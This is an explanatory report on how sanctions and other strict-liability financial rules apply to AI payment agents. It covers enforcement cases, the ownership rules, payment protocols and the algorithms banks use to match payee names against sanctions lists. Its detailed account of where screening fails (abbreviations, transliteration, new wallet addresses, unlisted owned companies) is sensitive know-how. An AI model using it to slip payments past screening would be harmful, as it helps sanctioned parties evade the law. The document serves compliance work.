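# Making autonomous financial agents obey strict-liability prohibitions

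## What a strict-liability prohibition demands

Under strict liability, a person is legally responsible for a forbidden act even without proof that they intended the result, knew about it or were careless. Several financial rules work this way. The most important are economic sanctions, which are a government's bans on dealings with particular people, companies, regimes or territories. A bank that pays a sanctioned company breaks the rule once the money goes out, even if nobody at the bank knew who owned the company.

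Banks try to obey sanctions law by using software to check customers and payments against official lists of sanctioned parties, and staff review the possible matches. This screening catches many forbidden payments but misses some. Since about 2025, companies have also begun to let software built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, choose and send payments, and sanctions law makes no exception for it. Whether anyone can hold such software to a rule that excuses no mistakes depends on what the rule requires, which varies considerably between prohibitions.

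### One payment under three standards

In the summer of 2022, Apple's Irish subsidiary, Apple Distribution International, made two payments totalling £635,618.75 from a British bank account to Okko, a Russian video-streaming company. The money was revenue from Okko's app in Apple's App Store. Okko belonged to JSC New Opportunities, a Russian company that the British government sanctioned on 29 June. The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the part of the UK Treasury that enforces these sanctions, later fined the subsidiary £390,000. Yet OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) records that the subsidiary had "neither intent, knowledge nor cause to actually suspect" a breach.

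The later of the two payments, £279,189.48, reached Okko on 28 July. If liability required intent, OFSI would have had to prove that the subsidiary meant this payment to go to a sanctioned party, and the case would have failed on OFSI's own findings.

Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable firm would take, and whether the subsidiary was negligent is arguable. It paid outside vendors to trace who owned its app developers, which OFSI calls good practice, and the vendors missed Okko's change of owner. But several news articles had reported the sale in May, and OFSI thought the company should have asked its Russian developers directly who owned them.

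Under strict liability, the breach was complete once the money reached Okko, because a sanctioned company owned it. The honest mistake and weak due diligence affected only how seriously OFSI viewed the breach.

The UK adopted this standard for civil penalties on 15 June 2022, six weeks before that payment. Until then, OFSI could fine a firm only by showing that the firm knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking sanctions. The Economic Crime (Transparency and Enforcement) Act 2022 removed that test, according to OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance* (2026). Criminal prosecution, which carries a maximum sentence of seven years in prison, still requires knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect.

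The Okko case offers something close to a controlled comparison. In April 2022 the same subsidiary had paid £1,160,278.39 to Okko and another company. Both had belonged to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which the UK sanctioned that month. These payments were larger than the later ones and raised much the same sanctions problem, but OFSI did not treat them as breaches because they came before the strict standard took effect. Firth and O'Connor (2026), two lawyers who reviewed the case, conclude in *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* that absence of fault may now reduce a penalty but cannot prevent one.

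The earlier summer payment, of £356,429.27, shows why an automated payer cannot rely only on checking a payment when the instruction is given. The subsidiary gave the instruction on 6 June, when paying Okko was lawful, so even a perfect check then would have found nothing wrong. Okko's owner was sanctioned on 29 June, and the funds went out on 30 June. OFSI treated the failure to cancel the payment as the breach. It conceded that the window for cancelling was narrow, and it included this payment only because another followed a month later.

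The intermediary bank was also liable. Deutsche Bank's London branch processed two payments that match these in payee, amount and date, and OFSI fined the bank £165,000 (*Imposition of Monetary Penalty*, 2026). The bank had screened Okko by name. Its list data already included JSC New Opportunities but did not connect the two companies, so the system raised no alert telling staff to review a possible match. OFSI accepted that the bank had no general duty to investigate its customer's customers, but the bank was still liable because it had made the forbidden payments.

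### What US sanctions forbid, and to whom

In the United States, the enforcing body is the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The civil standard is again strict. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), a person can in many cases be liable without knowing, or having reason to know, that a transaction was prohibited. The United States Code's *Penalties* (2023) section, part of the statute behind most of the programmes, allows a civil penalty against anyone who commits a violation but reserves the criminal penalty for a person who does so "willfully".

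These rules bind US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone inside the United States, and companies incorporated there, including their foreign branches. The programmes on Cuba, Iran and North Korea also apply to certain foreign companies that Americans own or control. Other foreigners have a narrower duty. They must not help anyone evade the rules or cause a US person to break them. Since dollar payments usually pass through a US bank, this duty still covers much of the world's trade.

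OFAC's principal list is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List). It names thousands of people, organisations, ships and aircraft, and OFAC updates it frequently. US persons generally may not deal with anyone on it and must freeze any of a listed party's property that comes into their possession. OFAC also keeps lists with narrower bans, such as a ban on trading a company's publicly listed shares. There is no list of people who are safe to pay, and OFAC will not certify that anyone is absent from its lists, so a payer never gets official confirmation that a payee is clear.

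A bank may have to block a payment that involves sanctions, not just reject it. Blocking a payment means freezing the money in a separate interest-bearing account in the United States. The sanctioned person still owns the funds, but nobody may transfer or use them without OFAC's permission. Rejecting a payment means refusing to carry it out, without freezing anything. A bank should reject a payment when the rules forbid the transaction but no blocked person (someone whose property the law requires others to freeze) has an interest in it, as can happen with a payment for goods bound for an embargoed territory. OFAC makes the same distinction with parcels. A shipping company must keep a parcel in which a blocked person has an interest, but it may send back one that was merely addressed to an embargoed place. Whether a firm blocks or rejects, it must report to OFAC within ten business days.

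Refusing a payment can itself break the rules, so a cautious machine should not always refuse. Suppose a blocked person sends $10,000 to an American wholesaler, and the wholesaler's software spots the name and returns the money. The software has then transferred blocked property, which the rules forbid. Paying can also be correct, because OFAC issues general licences, which permit a class of transactions for anyone who meets the conditions, and specific licences for named applicants. Software that refuses every payment involving a sanctioned party will also refuse lawful ones, an error known as over-refusal.

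Many blocked persons are not on any list. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons own a total of 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly. For example, a shipping firm is blocked if one blocked person owns 30 percent of it and another owns 25 percent.

Under the rule, a company blocked because of its ownership is itself a blocked person, so its entire stake in another company counts. If a blocked person owns 50 percent of a holding company that owns 50 percent of a mine, both companies are blocked, even though multiplying the shares gives the person only a quarter of the mine. If the person owned 49 percent of the holding company and no other blocked owner were involved, neither company would be blocked. Whether an ordinary payment is a violation can therefore depend on one percentage point of ownership, which may be recorded in a private share register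 abroad.

The US test counts only ownership, while the UK rule also covers companies that a sanctioned person controls. Even in the United States, ownership below 50 percent no longer gives much assurance that a transaction is allowed. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, interprets OFAC's March 2026 guidance on sham transactions as turning the rule into a minimum. Its main example is GVA Capital, a San Francisco investment firm that OFAC fined about $216 million in 2025 for managing money for the sanctioned Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov. GVA had a legal opinion that the investing entity fell short of the threshold, but OFAC rejected it because Kerimov had kept an interest in the property itself and GVA knew this. The case shows that the percentage alone cannot clear a transaction, but it is weak evidence of how OFAC would treat an innocent payer,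 because GVA knew of Kerimov's interest.

### Strict liability, discretionary enforcement

OFAC can respond to a violation by taking no action, sending a cautionary letter, publishing a finding of violation, imposing or settling a penalty, or referring the matter to prosecutors. In choosing, it weighs whether the conduct was wilful or reckless, who knew about it, how much harm it did, and how good the firm's compliance programme was. Fault therefore affects OFAC's response, even though it has no bearing on whether a civil violation occurred.

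OFSI works in a similar way. Its 2026 framework sorts breaches into four levels of seriousness. *Carrot over the stick*, a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith, gives indicative outcomes ranging from a private warning letter for the least serious breaches to a criminal referral or a near-maximum penalty for the most serious. Between these extremes, OFSI can name a firm publicly without fining it. Its *Financial sanctions enforcement* page lists firms treated this way for making funds available to a sanctioned person, including the payments company Wise in 2023 and Vanquis Bank in 2025.

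Public enforcement is rare. OFSI has handled more than 1,400 cases since 2021 and, according to Firth and O'Connor, has published 18 enforcement decisions, about one for every eighty cases. The legal guide Chambers' *US Economic Sanctions* (2026) counts 14 public settlements or penalties by OFAC in 2025 and five in 2026 up to August. These numbers do not show how likely a fine is after a breach, because some cases will have involved no breach and many breaches are never discovered.

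The prohibition is therefore nearly absolute. No amount of care makes a forbidden payment lawful, so a firm cannot allow itself, say, three a year. But a firm that breaks the rule once, had sensible controls in place and reports itself promptly will often get a letter instead of a penalty. An automated payer should make no forbidden payments, but because it will probably make one eventually, the firm also needs evidence that its controls were reasonable.

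### What a payer must know in order to comply

Strict-liability prohibitions apply regardless of the violator's state of mind. They differ in which facts a person needs to know to obey them, and this largely determines how much of the compliance work software can do.

For some rules, the fact is whether a party to the transaction is on a list. The list is public, but it may be unclear whether the party to the transaction is the one listed. Occasionally this is easy to determine. OFAC now lists some digital wallets by address, and because an address is a fixed string of characters, a computer can tell with certainty whether a payment is going to a listed one. *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* (Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) starts from OFAC's addition of two wallets with links to Iran's central bank in 2026. Names of people and companies are much harder to match,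 because one person's name can have many spellings and many people can share a name.

Complying with ownership rules depends on knowing who owns a company, which may not be public anywhere. Flawless name-matching would not have stopped the Okko payments, because Okko's name was not in the list data. Its ownership was covered in press reports but not in the data the bank had bought, and in mid-2022 Russia was withdrawing information from its company registers. A payer can therefore follow its procedure exactly and still break the law. Better software helps only to the extent that someone can find out who the owners are.

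The easiest rules for a machine to follow depend on dates and amounts. One example from securities trading is Rule 105 of Regulation M, a US Securities and Exchange Commission rule on short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Short selling just before a company sells new shares to the public can push down the offering price, and the short seller can then buy in the offering at that lower price. Rule 105 therefore bars anyone who sold the stock short during a restricted period, usually the five business days before the offering is priced, from buying shares in the offering. It covers most offerings that an underwriter has firmly committed to sell, and it applies whatever the reason for the short sale.

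Say a fund sells 10,000 shares short on Monday to hedge another position. On Wednesday the company announces an offering, and on Thursday it sets the price. The short sale remains lawful, but the fund may not buy in the offering unless it fits one of a few exceptions, such as having bought back the shorted shares in time and in the prescribed way. Before bidding, the fund needs to check the pricing date against its own trading records, which a short program can do.

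Section 16(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the short-swing profit rule, is just as mechanical. It applies to a listed company's directors, officers and holders of more than 10 percent of a class of its shares. If one of them buys and sells the company's shares in less than six months, in either order, the company can recover the profit, whether or not the person had inside information. The section does not forbid the trade itself.

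Courts compute that gain by matching the lowest purchase prices with the highest sale prices, which can produce a "profit" for someone who lost money. If, within six months, a director buys 100 shares at $10, sells 100 at $6, buys 100 at $20 and sells 100 at $15, the director spends $3,000 and receives $2,100, a loss of $900. The court matches the $10 purchase with the $15 sale and disregards the loss on the other pair, so the director owes the company $500. The result is harsh, but anyone with the trade dates and prices could have calculated it in advance.

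A program cannot, by contrast, identify insider trading from a trade log alone. Under the main US anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, the authorities must show that the trader had material information that was not public, used it in breach of a duty, and acted with scienter, a guilty state of mind. Two people can therefore place identical orders in the same minute with only one of them breaking the law.

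### An invoice paid by software

Suppose a wholesaler uses software to pay its suppliers, and someone in accounts types an instruction to pay the invoices due this week. A language model reads the first invoice, from a parts dealer for $8,400. It looks up the dealer in the supplier records, finds that the bank details match and decides to pay. The model can only produce text, so it cannot send the money itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names an action, here "send payment", and gives the payee, account number, amount and reference. Ordinary software passes the request to the bank and returns the bank's reply to the model, which moves on to the next invoice.

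A model that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls is a language-model agent, and the code around it is the harness. The harness determines what the model sees, which tools it has, and whether anything checks a tool call before it takes effect. The wholesaler can therefore put a rule either in the model's written instructions or in the harness, where separate code can refuse the tool call.

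Suppose a blocked person owns 60 percent of the parts dealer. For a U.S. wholesaler, the payment is a violation once it goes through. Civil liability does not depend on whether the model misread a name, accepted a forged document or followed its instructions exactly. Because liability is strict, no one has to determine what the model "knew", a question that would be hard to avoid if an agent traded shares on inside information.

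Enzer and colleagues argue that an autonomous agent removes the traditional opportunities to vet a transaction, because no human handles it. This is overstated for banks. The screening of Okko was already automatic, and the system raised no alert, so reviewers had nothing to look at. The main loss is on the payer's side, where an accounts clerk might have found the supplier odd and asked a colleague. Enzer and colleagues mainly propose more automation, with sanctions checks at each layer between the instruction and the payment, and human review for suspicious cases.

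New technical standards are designed to work without the clerk. One of them, x402, comes from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and is named after the web status code 402, "Payment Required". When a program requests a data file, for example, the website responds with the code, a price and a wallet address. The program signs a payment in stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, and repeats its request with the payment attached. The site, or a service working for it, verifies and settles the payment, and the site sends the file. The exchange can take seconds and requires no account or invoice. A wallet address is the only information about the payee that the program is sure to receive, so a system that screens payees by name may not have one to check.

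The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, lets a shop check that an agent has permission to spend its user's money. The user signs a digital record, called a mandate, that states what the agent may buy and within what limits, such as running shoes under $120 by Friday. The agent can then complete the purchase without the user present, and the shop and the payment company can verify the signature. A valid mandate proves that the user agreed to the purchase, but it contains no information about who owns the shop, so an authorised payment can still violate sanctions.

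## How screening systems compare names

Suppose the agent asks the bank to pay one of the wholesaler's invoices, which comes from "Mellat Ins. Co." OFAC's lists include a Mellat Insurance Company, but a search for exact matches would miss it because the name on the invoice is abbreviated. The bank's software has to estimate whether the two names are similar enough for a person to review the payment, often using little more than a name and an address.

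### From payment message to candidates

Banks compare their own customers with the sanctions lists when an account opens and again at intervals, sometimes daily. They also compare the parties to a payment with the lists before the money leaves. The *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2019), published by the Wolfsberg Group of thirteen large international banks, describes payment screening as common practice for cross-border payments but unnecessary for many domestic ones, because the payee's bank is under the same law and should already have screened the payee.

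A cross-border payment travels as a message divided into fields. The guidance refers to the format used by SWIFT, a network that carries these messages between banks. In this format, Field 50 holds the payer's details, Field 59 the payee's, and Field 70 a free-text note about the purpose. Banks commonly screen the names and addresses of the parties, the names and codes of the banks involved, ships' registration numbers and the free-text note. The note may be the only place where a payment to an ordinary port agent mentions a sanctioned ship. Banks can leave out amounts, dates and reference numbers because these don't identify anyone involved.

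Screening software usually normalises the text first, putting every letter in lower case, stripping the punctuation and replacing common abbreviations with full words. It then looks for candidates, since a careful comparison with every name and alias on every list would be slow. OpenSanctions, which maintains a public database of sanctioned parties, explains in *Tuning the matching algorithm* how its open-source software does this. A search index retrieves a broad set of possible matches, and a more careful algorithm then scores each one. If the index fails to retrieve the listed party, the scoring algorithm never compares it with the payee.

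Banks also deliberately leave some listed names out of screening. Some authorities publish weak aliases, such as nicknames, acronyms and very short names, which would match many innocent people. The Wolfsberg Group does not expect banks to screen against these, so a payment to "Ahmed the Tall", its example of a nickname, may go through without being checked against that alias.

### Counting edits

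The simplest measure of similarity is Levenshtein distance, or edit distance. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. A computer finds it by solving the problem for the first few characters of each string and working up to the whole. Write d(i, j) for the distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j characters of the other. If either string is empty, the distance is the length of the other, so d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j. In every other case:

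d(i, j) = the smallest of d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, and d(i−1, j−1) + c

Here c is 0 if the i-th character of the first string equals the j-th character of the second, and 1 if it does not. The three options correspond to deleting a character, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. Two edits matter more in a short name than in a long one, so screening software usually converts the distance into a score between 0 and 1:

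similarity = 1 − (distance ÷ length of the longer string)

In the Federal Reserve Board working paper *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested such measures on names from OFAC's lists. For each listed name, they used a language model to help produce a plausible variant and a similar name that belongs to someone else. For Mellat Insurance Company, the variant was "Mellat Ins. Co." and the look-alike was "Mellot Insurance Corp."

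The listed name has 24 characters. Shortening "Insurance" to "Ins." takes six edits, since one letter is replaced with a full stop and five are deleted. Shortening "Company" to "Co." takes five, one replacement and four deletions. That makes 11 edits, so the similarity is 1 − 11/24 = 0.54. The look-alike takes one edit to change "Mellat" to "Mellot" and four to change "Company" to "Corp.", so its similarity is 1 − 5/24 = 0.79. A system that raised an alert at 0.75 would stop the payment to the other firm and let the payment to the sanctioned insurer through.

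Edit distance goes wrong here because it counts every character equally. An abbreviation removes many characters but still refers to the same company, while a single different vowel may mean a different company. The same problem appeared across Allen and Hatfield's 260 company names and 429 street addresses, where the string-matching methods gave true variants and look-alikes similar scores on average. These pairs were meant to be difficult, though, and most real payments go to people whose names resemble nothing on the list.

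### Letters, sounds and words

Jaro-Winkler similarity is more forgiving of abbreviations. Matthew Jaro used the original score to match records from a 1985 census of Tampa, Florida, and William Winkler later added a bonus for names that begin alike. The method counts the characters that two strings share in roughly the same place. If the longer string has L characters, two equal characters match when they are at most L/2 − 1 positions apart, with L/2 rounded down. With m matches, the Jaro score is:

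Jaro = (m/A + m/B + (m − t)/m) ÷ 3

A and B are the lengths of the two strings, and t is half the number of matched characters that come in a different order. If nothing matches, the score is 0. Winkler's bonus depends on p, the number of identical characters at the start, up to a maximum of four:

Jaro-Winkler = Jaro + 0.1 × p × (1 − Jaro)

"Mellat" and "Mellot" share five of their six letters, in the same order, so their Jaro score is (5/6 + 5/6 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.89. The bonus for their four identical opening letters raises it to 0.93. For the full names as written, Jaro-Winkler gives the true variant 0.88 and the look-alike 0.89. The abbreviation now lowers the score much less, but the look-alike still wrongly ranks first. The bonus cannot correct this because all three names start with "Mell".

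Phonetic matching compares how names sound. Soundex, an old American method for indexing surnames, keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, giving similar sounds the same digit. "Mohammed" and "Muhammad" therefore match, because both become M530. Soundex also wrongly matches some different names, such as "Mellat" and "Mellot" (both M430), and misses variants that differ in the first letter, such as "Gaddafi" (G310) and "Qaddafi" (Q310). In 2023 OpenSanctions switched to Metaphone, another phonetic algorithm, because it matches non-English names more precisely, according to OpenSanctions' *Announcing the logic-v1 scoring mechanism* (2023).

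Token-based scores compare names word by word. The token sort method puts the words of each name in alphabetical order before measuring edit distance, so "Insurance Company Mellat" perfectly matches the listed name "Mellat Insurance Company". The token set method separates the words that both names contain from the rest, builds new strings from the two groups, and takes the highest score from comparing those strings. This helps when someone leaves out a word, but a name that consists entirely of words from the other name scores 100 percent, so a payment addressed only to "Insurance Company" would perfectly match "Mellat Insurance Company".

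OFAC's own search page combines several of these methods. According to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, the page compares the whole name with each listed name by Jaro-Winkler. It also splits the name into words, scores each word by Jaro-Winkler and Soundex, and combines the results. The user sees the higher of the two scores. In January 2021 OFAC added another algorithm and kept the existing two, according to its *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021). The new algorithm was probably edit distance, which Allen and Hatfield list among the tool's current methods. OFAC advised anyone who had tested the old version to test again, because the same name could now produce different results.

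OFAC intends this page for individual users and asks people not to search it continually with automated systems. It offers the lists as downloadable files instead, so an automated payer such as the wholesaler's agent needs its own copy of the data and matching software, or a supplier that has both.

### What normalising repairs and breaks

Allen and Hatfield's normalisation routine makes 17 replacements in company names and 37 in addresses. It expands "co" to "company" and "corp" to "corporation", but has no entry for "ins". The variant therefore becomes "mellat ins company", six edits from the listed name, while the look-alike becomes "mellot insurance corporation", eight edits away. The true variant now ranks first, but by only two edits. Adding an entry for "ins" would make the variant match the listed name exactly.

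| Comparison with "Mellat Insurance Company" | "Mellat Ins. Co." (same firm) | "Mellot Insurance Corp." (different firm) |
|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein, names as written | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Jaro-Winkler, names as written | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Levenshtein, after normalising | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Levenshtein, with "ins" also expanded | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Levenshtein, first word only | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Normalising names reduces missed matches more than false positives. In another of Allen and Hatfield's examples, the listed name is NPC International, the variant is "N.P.C. Int'l" and the look-alike is "NVC International". After normalisation the variant is identical to the listed name, but the look-alike still scores 0.94 because it differs by only one of 17 characters. Overall, normalising closed more than half of the gap in detection between string matching and language models, but it hardly changed the gap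 in false positives.

Replacement tables also introduce errors, because one abbreviation can stand for several words. Allen and Hatfield point out that "St." can mean "Saint" as well as "Street". With their table, "St. Mary's Lane" becomes "street marys lane" and no longer matches "Saint Mary's Lane". The same table turns "s" into "south", so the Italian address "Via S. Maria" becomes "via south maria", although the S. stands for "Santa". If both records use the same abbreviation, the mistake doesn't prevent a match, because the software expands both in the same way.

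Expanding a legal form can also make the names of unrelated companies look alike. The names of two invented firms, Vesta LLC and Delta LLC, differ by two letters out of nine characters, for a similarity of 0.78. If "LLC" is expanded to "limited liability company", they still differ by two letters, but each name is now 31 characters long, so the similarity rises to 0.94.

OpenSanctions' newer software identifies what kind of word each part of a name is before comparing names. *Rosetta, not Roulette* (OpenSanctions, 2025) gives the example of Sparkles Business Corporation and Sporks Business Corporation, which score as an 89 percent match on plain edit distance. The software recognises "Business Corporation" as generic, gives it little weight and compares mainly "Sparkles" with "Sporks", which lowers the score to 50 percent. It also treats "LLC" and "Limited Liability Corporation" as the same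 legal form, so two records of one firm can match precisely. The method depends on recognising the generic words, so a misspelling such as "Lymited" can defeat it.

For the Mellat names, removing the generic words raises the score instead, to 0.83, because "Mellat" and "Mellot" differ by only one letter in six. The names alone don't show whether "Mellot" is another insurer or a clerk's misspelling of the sanctioned one. Allen and Hatfield could label it a different firm because they had set up the test that way, but a bank would have to check the address or a registration number, or ask the customer.

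### Names from other alphabets

A name often has more than one accepted transliteration, or spelling in another alphabet. The Russian forename Алексей can become "Alexey" or "Aleksei", which are three edits apart and have a similarity of only 0.57. Arabic usually leaves short vowels unwritten, so whoever writes an Arabic name in Latin letters has to supply them. Chinese names lose information when written in Latin letters, because many different characters share one spelling. People who emigrate may also change their names. OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical man recorded as Mohammed Al-Fulan, Mo Alfolan and Mike Fuller. An edit-distance threshold loose enough to match "Mike Fuller" to the other two names would also match a great many unrelated people.

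OpenSanctions first tried to choose one correct form for each name, but gave up because many people have several equally valid names. It now uses a dictionary of variants, drawn largely from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. The dictionary lists 1.16 million spellings of more than 161,000 given and family names. The entry for the Arabic name Abd al-Karim has 23 spellings in eight scripts. When two records contain different spellings from the same entry, the software can match them without measuring how similar the letters are. It transliterates only where the conversion is reliable and otherwise compares names in their original script.

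A dictionary works less well for companies, whose names are often invented. Company names may also be only partly translated. One Russian company is on the US list as "LIMITED LIABILITY COMPANY PROMLOGISTIKA", with only its legal form translated into English. An invoice might give the name as "Promlogistika OOO", using the Russian abbreviation. The two strings differ in length by 22 characters, so their edit-distance similarity cannot exceed 0.44, even though a Russian accountant would see at once that they could be the same firm.

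Transliteration also limits how far Allen and Hatfield's results apply. Their test covered organisations in ten countries whose main languages use the Latin alphabet and left out individuals. They report that the most common original languages on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, for which normalisation is less reliable.

Small spelling differences can prevent screening software from matching a customer to a sanctions list, as a penalty notice that OFSI published in January 2026 shows. On 6 February 2023, a British citizen under UK sanctions used a UK passport to open a current account at Halifax, part of Bank of Scotland. Compared with the UK list, the passport had one changed letter and one extra letter in the forename, one changed letter in the surname, and no middle name. The changed letters are common variants in English spellings of Russian names. The bank's sanctions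 software raised no alert, and between 8 and 24 February the bank processed 24 payments to or from the account, worth £77,383.39.

The same pattern of changes can make a match fail. In an invented example, the list has "Yuri Petrovich Belyaev" and the passport has "Iurii Beliaev". If the middle name is left out of the comparison, three edits separate the names and their similarity is 0.77. If it is included, the similarity drops to 0.50. Soundex doesn't match the forenames either, because it codes "Yuri" as Y600 and "Iurii" as I600.

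The bank already had the passport spelling of the name in a commercial list that it used to check for politically exposed persons, people whose public positions put them at higher risk of involvement in corruption. This check produced an alert on 7 February, the day after the account opened, but the bank did not start its review until 20 February. A reviewer then found that the customer had been sanctioned, but wrongly concluded that both the UK and the EU had lifted the sanctions, when only the EU had done so. The bank had not explicitly told reviewers to pass every possible sanctions connection to a specialist team. Of the £76,000 paid into the account, £75,000 arrived between the start of that review and 24 February, when an investigation of a related account revealed the mistake.

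OFSI fined the bank £160,000, half what it would have imposed if the bank had not reported itself. It thought the bank might have prevented the failure by making its software recognise the letter changes or by adding alternative spellings to its list. UK law does not require firms to buy commercial sanctions lists, but OFSI expects those with greater exposure to improve the official list in some way.

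### Surnames with more than one part

Bank of America's screening software could not identify possible matches to listed people with multiple or multi-part surnames. Such surnames are normal in Spanish-speaking countries, where people usually take one from each parent. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for July 24, 2014* (2014), the bank processed 208 transactions worth about $91,192 between 2005 and 2009 for people whom OFAC had listed under its narcotics sanctions. It also failed to block five accounts properly.

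OFAC does not explain what went wrong inside the software, but comparing surname fields as whole strings could cause such a fault. Suppose the list gives a man's surname as "Gomez Herrera" and the bank has recorded only "Gomez". The software would find eight edits in 13 characters, a similarity of 0.38. The result would be hardly better if a clerk had entered "Gomez" as a middle name and "Herrera" as the surname. Comparing the surnames word by word would find an exact match for the word that both records share.

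Separate name fields can improve or worsen matching. OpenSanctions' newer software compares first names only with first names and surnames only with surnames, which prevents many matches between unrelated people. But this works only if whoever filled in the fields divided the name correctly. Payment messages often contain the payee's name as a single line of text, so the software has to guess where the surname begins.

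Bank of America agreed to pay $16,562,700, more than 180 times the value of the transactions. The amount was so high mainly because the bank did not fix the fault until February 2009, although at least one compliance official knew about it by October 2006. OFAC judged that the bank had shown reckless disregard for the rules and treated the 79 transactions from 6 October 2006 onwards as egregious, its category for the most serious cases.

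### Birth dates and other identifiers

Once a name looks similar enough to one on a sanctions list, other details can help establish whether it belongs to the listed person. Lists often include a date of birth, place of birth or nationality. The Wolfsberg Group regards these mainly as aids for assessing an alert. It does not expect banks to search for them without a name, since thousands of people share any given date of birth.

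Some systems include these details in the score. OpenSanctions' software lowers a match's score when the country, date of birth, gender or address differs from the list. The screening company ComplyAdvantage presents its score as the probability that an analyst would escalate the match. According to the company's *How the Search Algorithm Works*, an exact name match can affect that probability very strongly or not at all, depending on how rare the name is. A slightly misspelled match on a rare name may therefore be much stronger evidence than a perfect match on a very common one. OFAC's tool, by contrast, bases its score on the name alone.

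Lowering a match score when birth dates differ reduces false positives, but an error in a date can then hide a real match. If a clerk swaps the day and the month, the correct person's score may fall below the match threshold. Birth dates are also less useful in payment screening, because a bank usually knows its own customer's date of birth but not the payee's.

### Wallet addresses and owners

OpenSanctions can match ships, securities, some companies and cryptocurrency wallets by their official numbers or addresses, without using names. For a wallet, the software checks whether the payee's address is identical to a listed one. A similarity score would be useless because an address that differs by one character normally refers to a different wallet.

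Even exact matching of identifiers depends on normalising them correctly. OFAC's tool matches identification numbers exactly, so OFAC advises users to search both with and without punctuation. Capital letters cause a similar problem in wallet addresses. Capitalisation doesn't change which account an Ethereum address refers to, but older Bitcoin addresses are case-sensitive, so software that converts every address to lower case would corrupt the older Bitcoin ones.

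Even when the comparison is correct, finding no match for a wallet address is weak evidence that its owner isn't sanctioned. Anyone can create a new address in seconds for free, and OFAC can list only the addresses it has discovered. An agent that pays through x402 and checks only the address could therefore pay someone whose name is on the SDN List.

Comparing names can also miss companies that are blocked because of who owns them. If Mellat Insurance Company wholly owned a firm called Blue Harbour Trading, the 50 percent rule would block that firm, but the two names share no words and no sensible threshold would match them. A shared word can mislead too, because "mellat" is Persian for "nation" and unrelated companies may use it.

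Name matching can catch a company owned by a blocked party only after someone has traced the ownership and added the company to the list data. That step was missing when Deutsche Bank screened Okko. Someone has to repeat the work as shares change hands, because a company can become blocked without changing its name.

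## Setting the match threshold and cutting false positives

The bank sets a match threshold, such as 85 out of 100, for the software that scores payees' names against the sanctions lists. Any score that reaches the threshold stops the payment and raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more sanctioned parties but also stops more innocent ones. Even with good software, nearly all alerts concern innocent people because true matches are rare.

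### Why most alerts are false

Recall is the share of true matches that raise an alert, and precision is the share of alerts that are true matches. Suppose a bank screens a million payments in a month and ten of them involve someone on a list. At a threshold of 85, the software raises 5,000 alerts, nine of which are true matches. Its recall is 9/10, or 90 percent, but its precision is 9/5,000, or 0.18 percent.

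The software stops only about one innocent payment in 200. But 999,990 of the payments are innocent, so this small error rate produces 4,991 false positives. Write p for the share of payments that involve a listed party (the base rate), r for recall and f for the share of innocent payments that raise an alert. Then:

precision = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

To make half of its alerts true matches without changing recall, the bank would have to cut its false-positive rate, f, from one in 200 to about one in 111,000.

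Under this formula, a matching system can also have far higher precision in a test than in use. If half the payments in a test were true matches, software with the same r and f would have a precision of 99.4 percent. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even less informative, because software that never raised an alert would be correct for 99.999 percent of this bank's payments.

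Kim and Yang, in *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening* (2024), put false positives at more than 90 percent of all alerts. In a 2022 impact assessment, the European Commission reported that screening flagged between 0.4 and 9.4 percent of cross-border instant payments in euros, and that as many as 99.8 percent of those alerts were false. The Commission got these numbers from payment companies, which had a reason to emphasize the burden of screening, and it did not audit them.

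Instant payments leave no time for a review, so the payer's bank either rejects a flagged payment or sends it later as an ordinary transfer. The European Commission estimated that each percentage point of rejections stopped about 150,000 instant payments from reaching the payee. EU lawmakers gave false positives as one reason for their 2024 regulation, according to Hogan Lovells' *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU Restricted Party Screening*. The regulation moves banks from screening each instant payment to screening their own customers, as the law firm HFW explains in *SEPA and Instant Payments*. Banks must do this at least once a day and whenever new sanctions take effect, according to Oliver Wyman's *Managing Risk And Reward In Instant Payments Regulation*.

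Banks can then use birth dates to rule out more namesakes, and they no longer repeat the comparison for every payment. This removes many false positives without raising the threshold. But this approach relies on the payee's bank to screen the payee under the same law, as with domestic payments, so it cannot replace payment screening for most of the world.

### When an alert is worth raising

A precision of 0.18 percent may look wasteful, but it can be sensible if a miss costs far more than a review. Suppose reviewing an alert costs R, missing a true match costs M, and a particular comparison has a probability q of being a true match. Raising the alert costs R. Staying silent costs nothing if the payee is innocent and M if not, which is q × M on average. The alert is therefore worth raising when q × M is greater than R, or:

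q > R ÷ M

If a review costs $20 and a miss costs $100,000, the cutoff is 0.02 percent. A bank following this rule would review even an alert with a 99.9 percent chance of being false.

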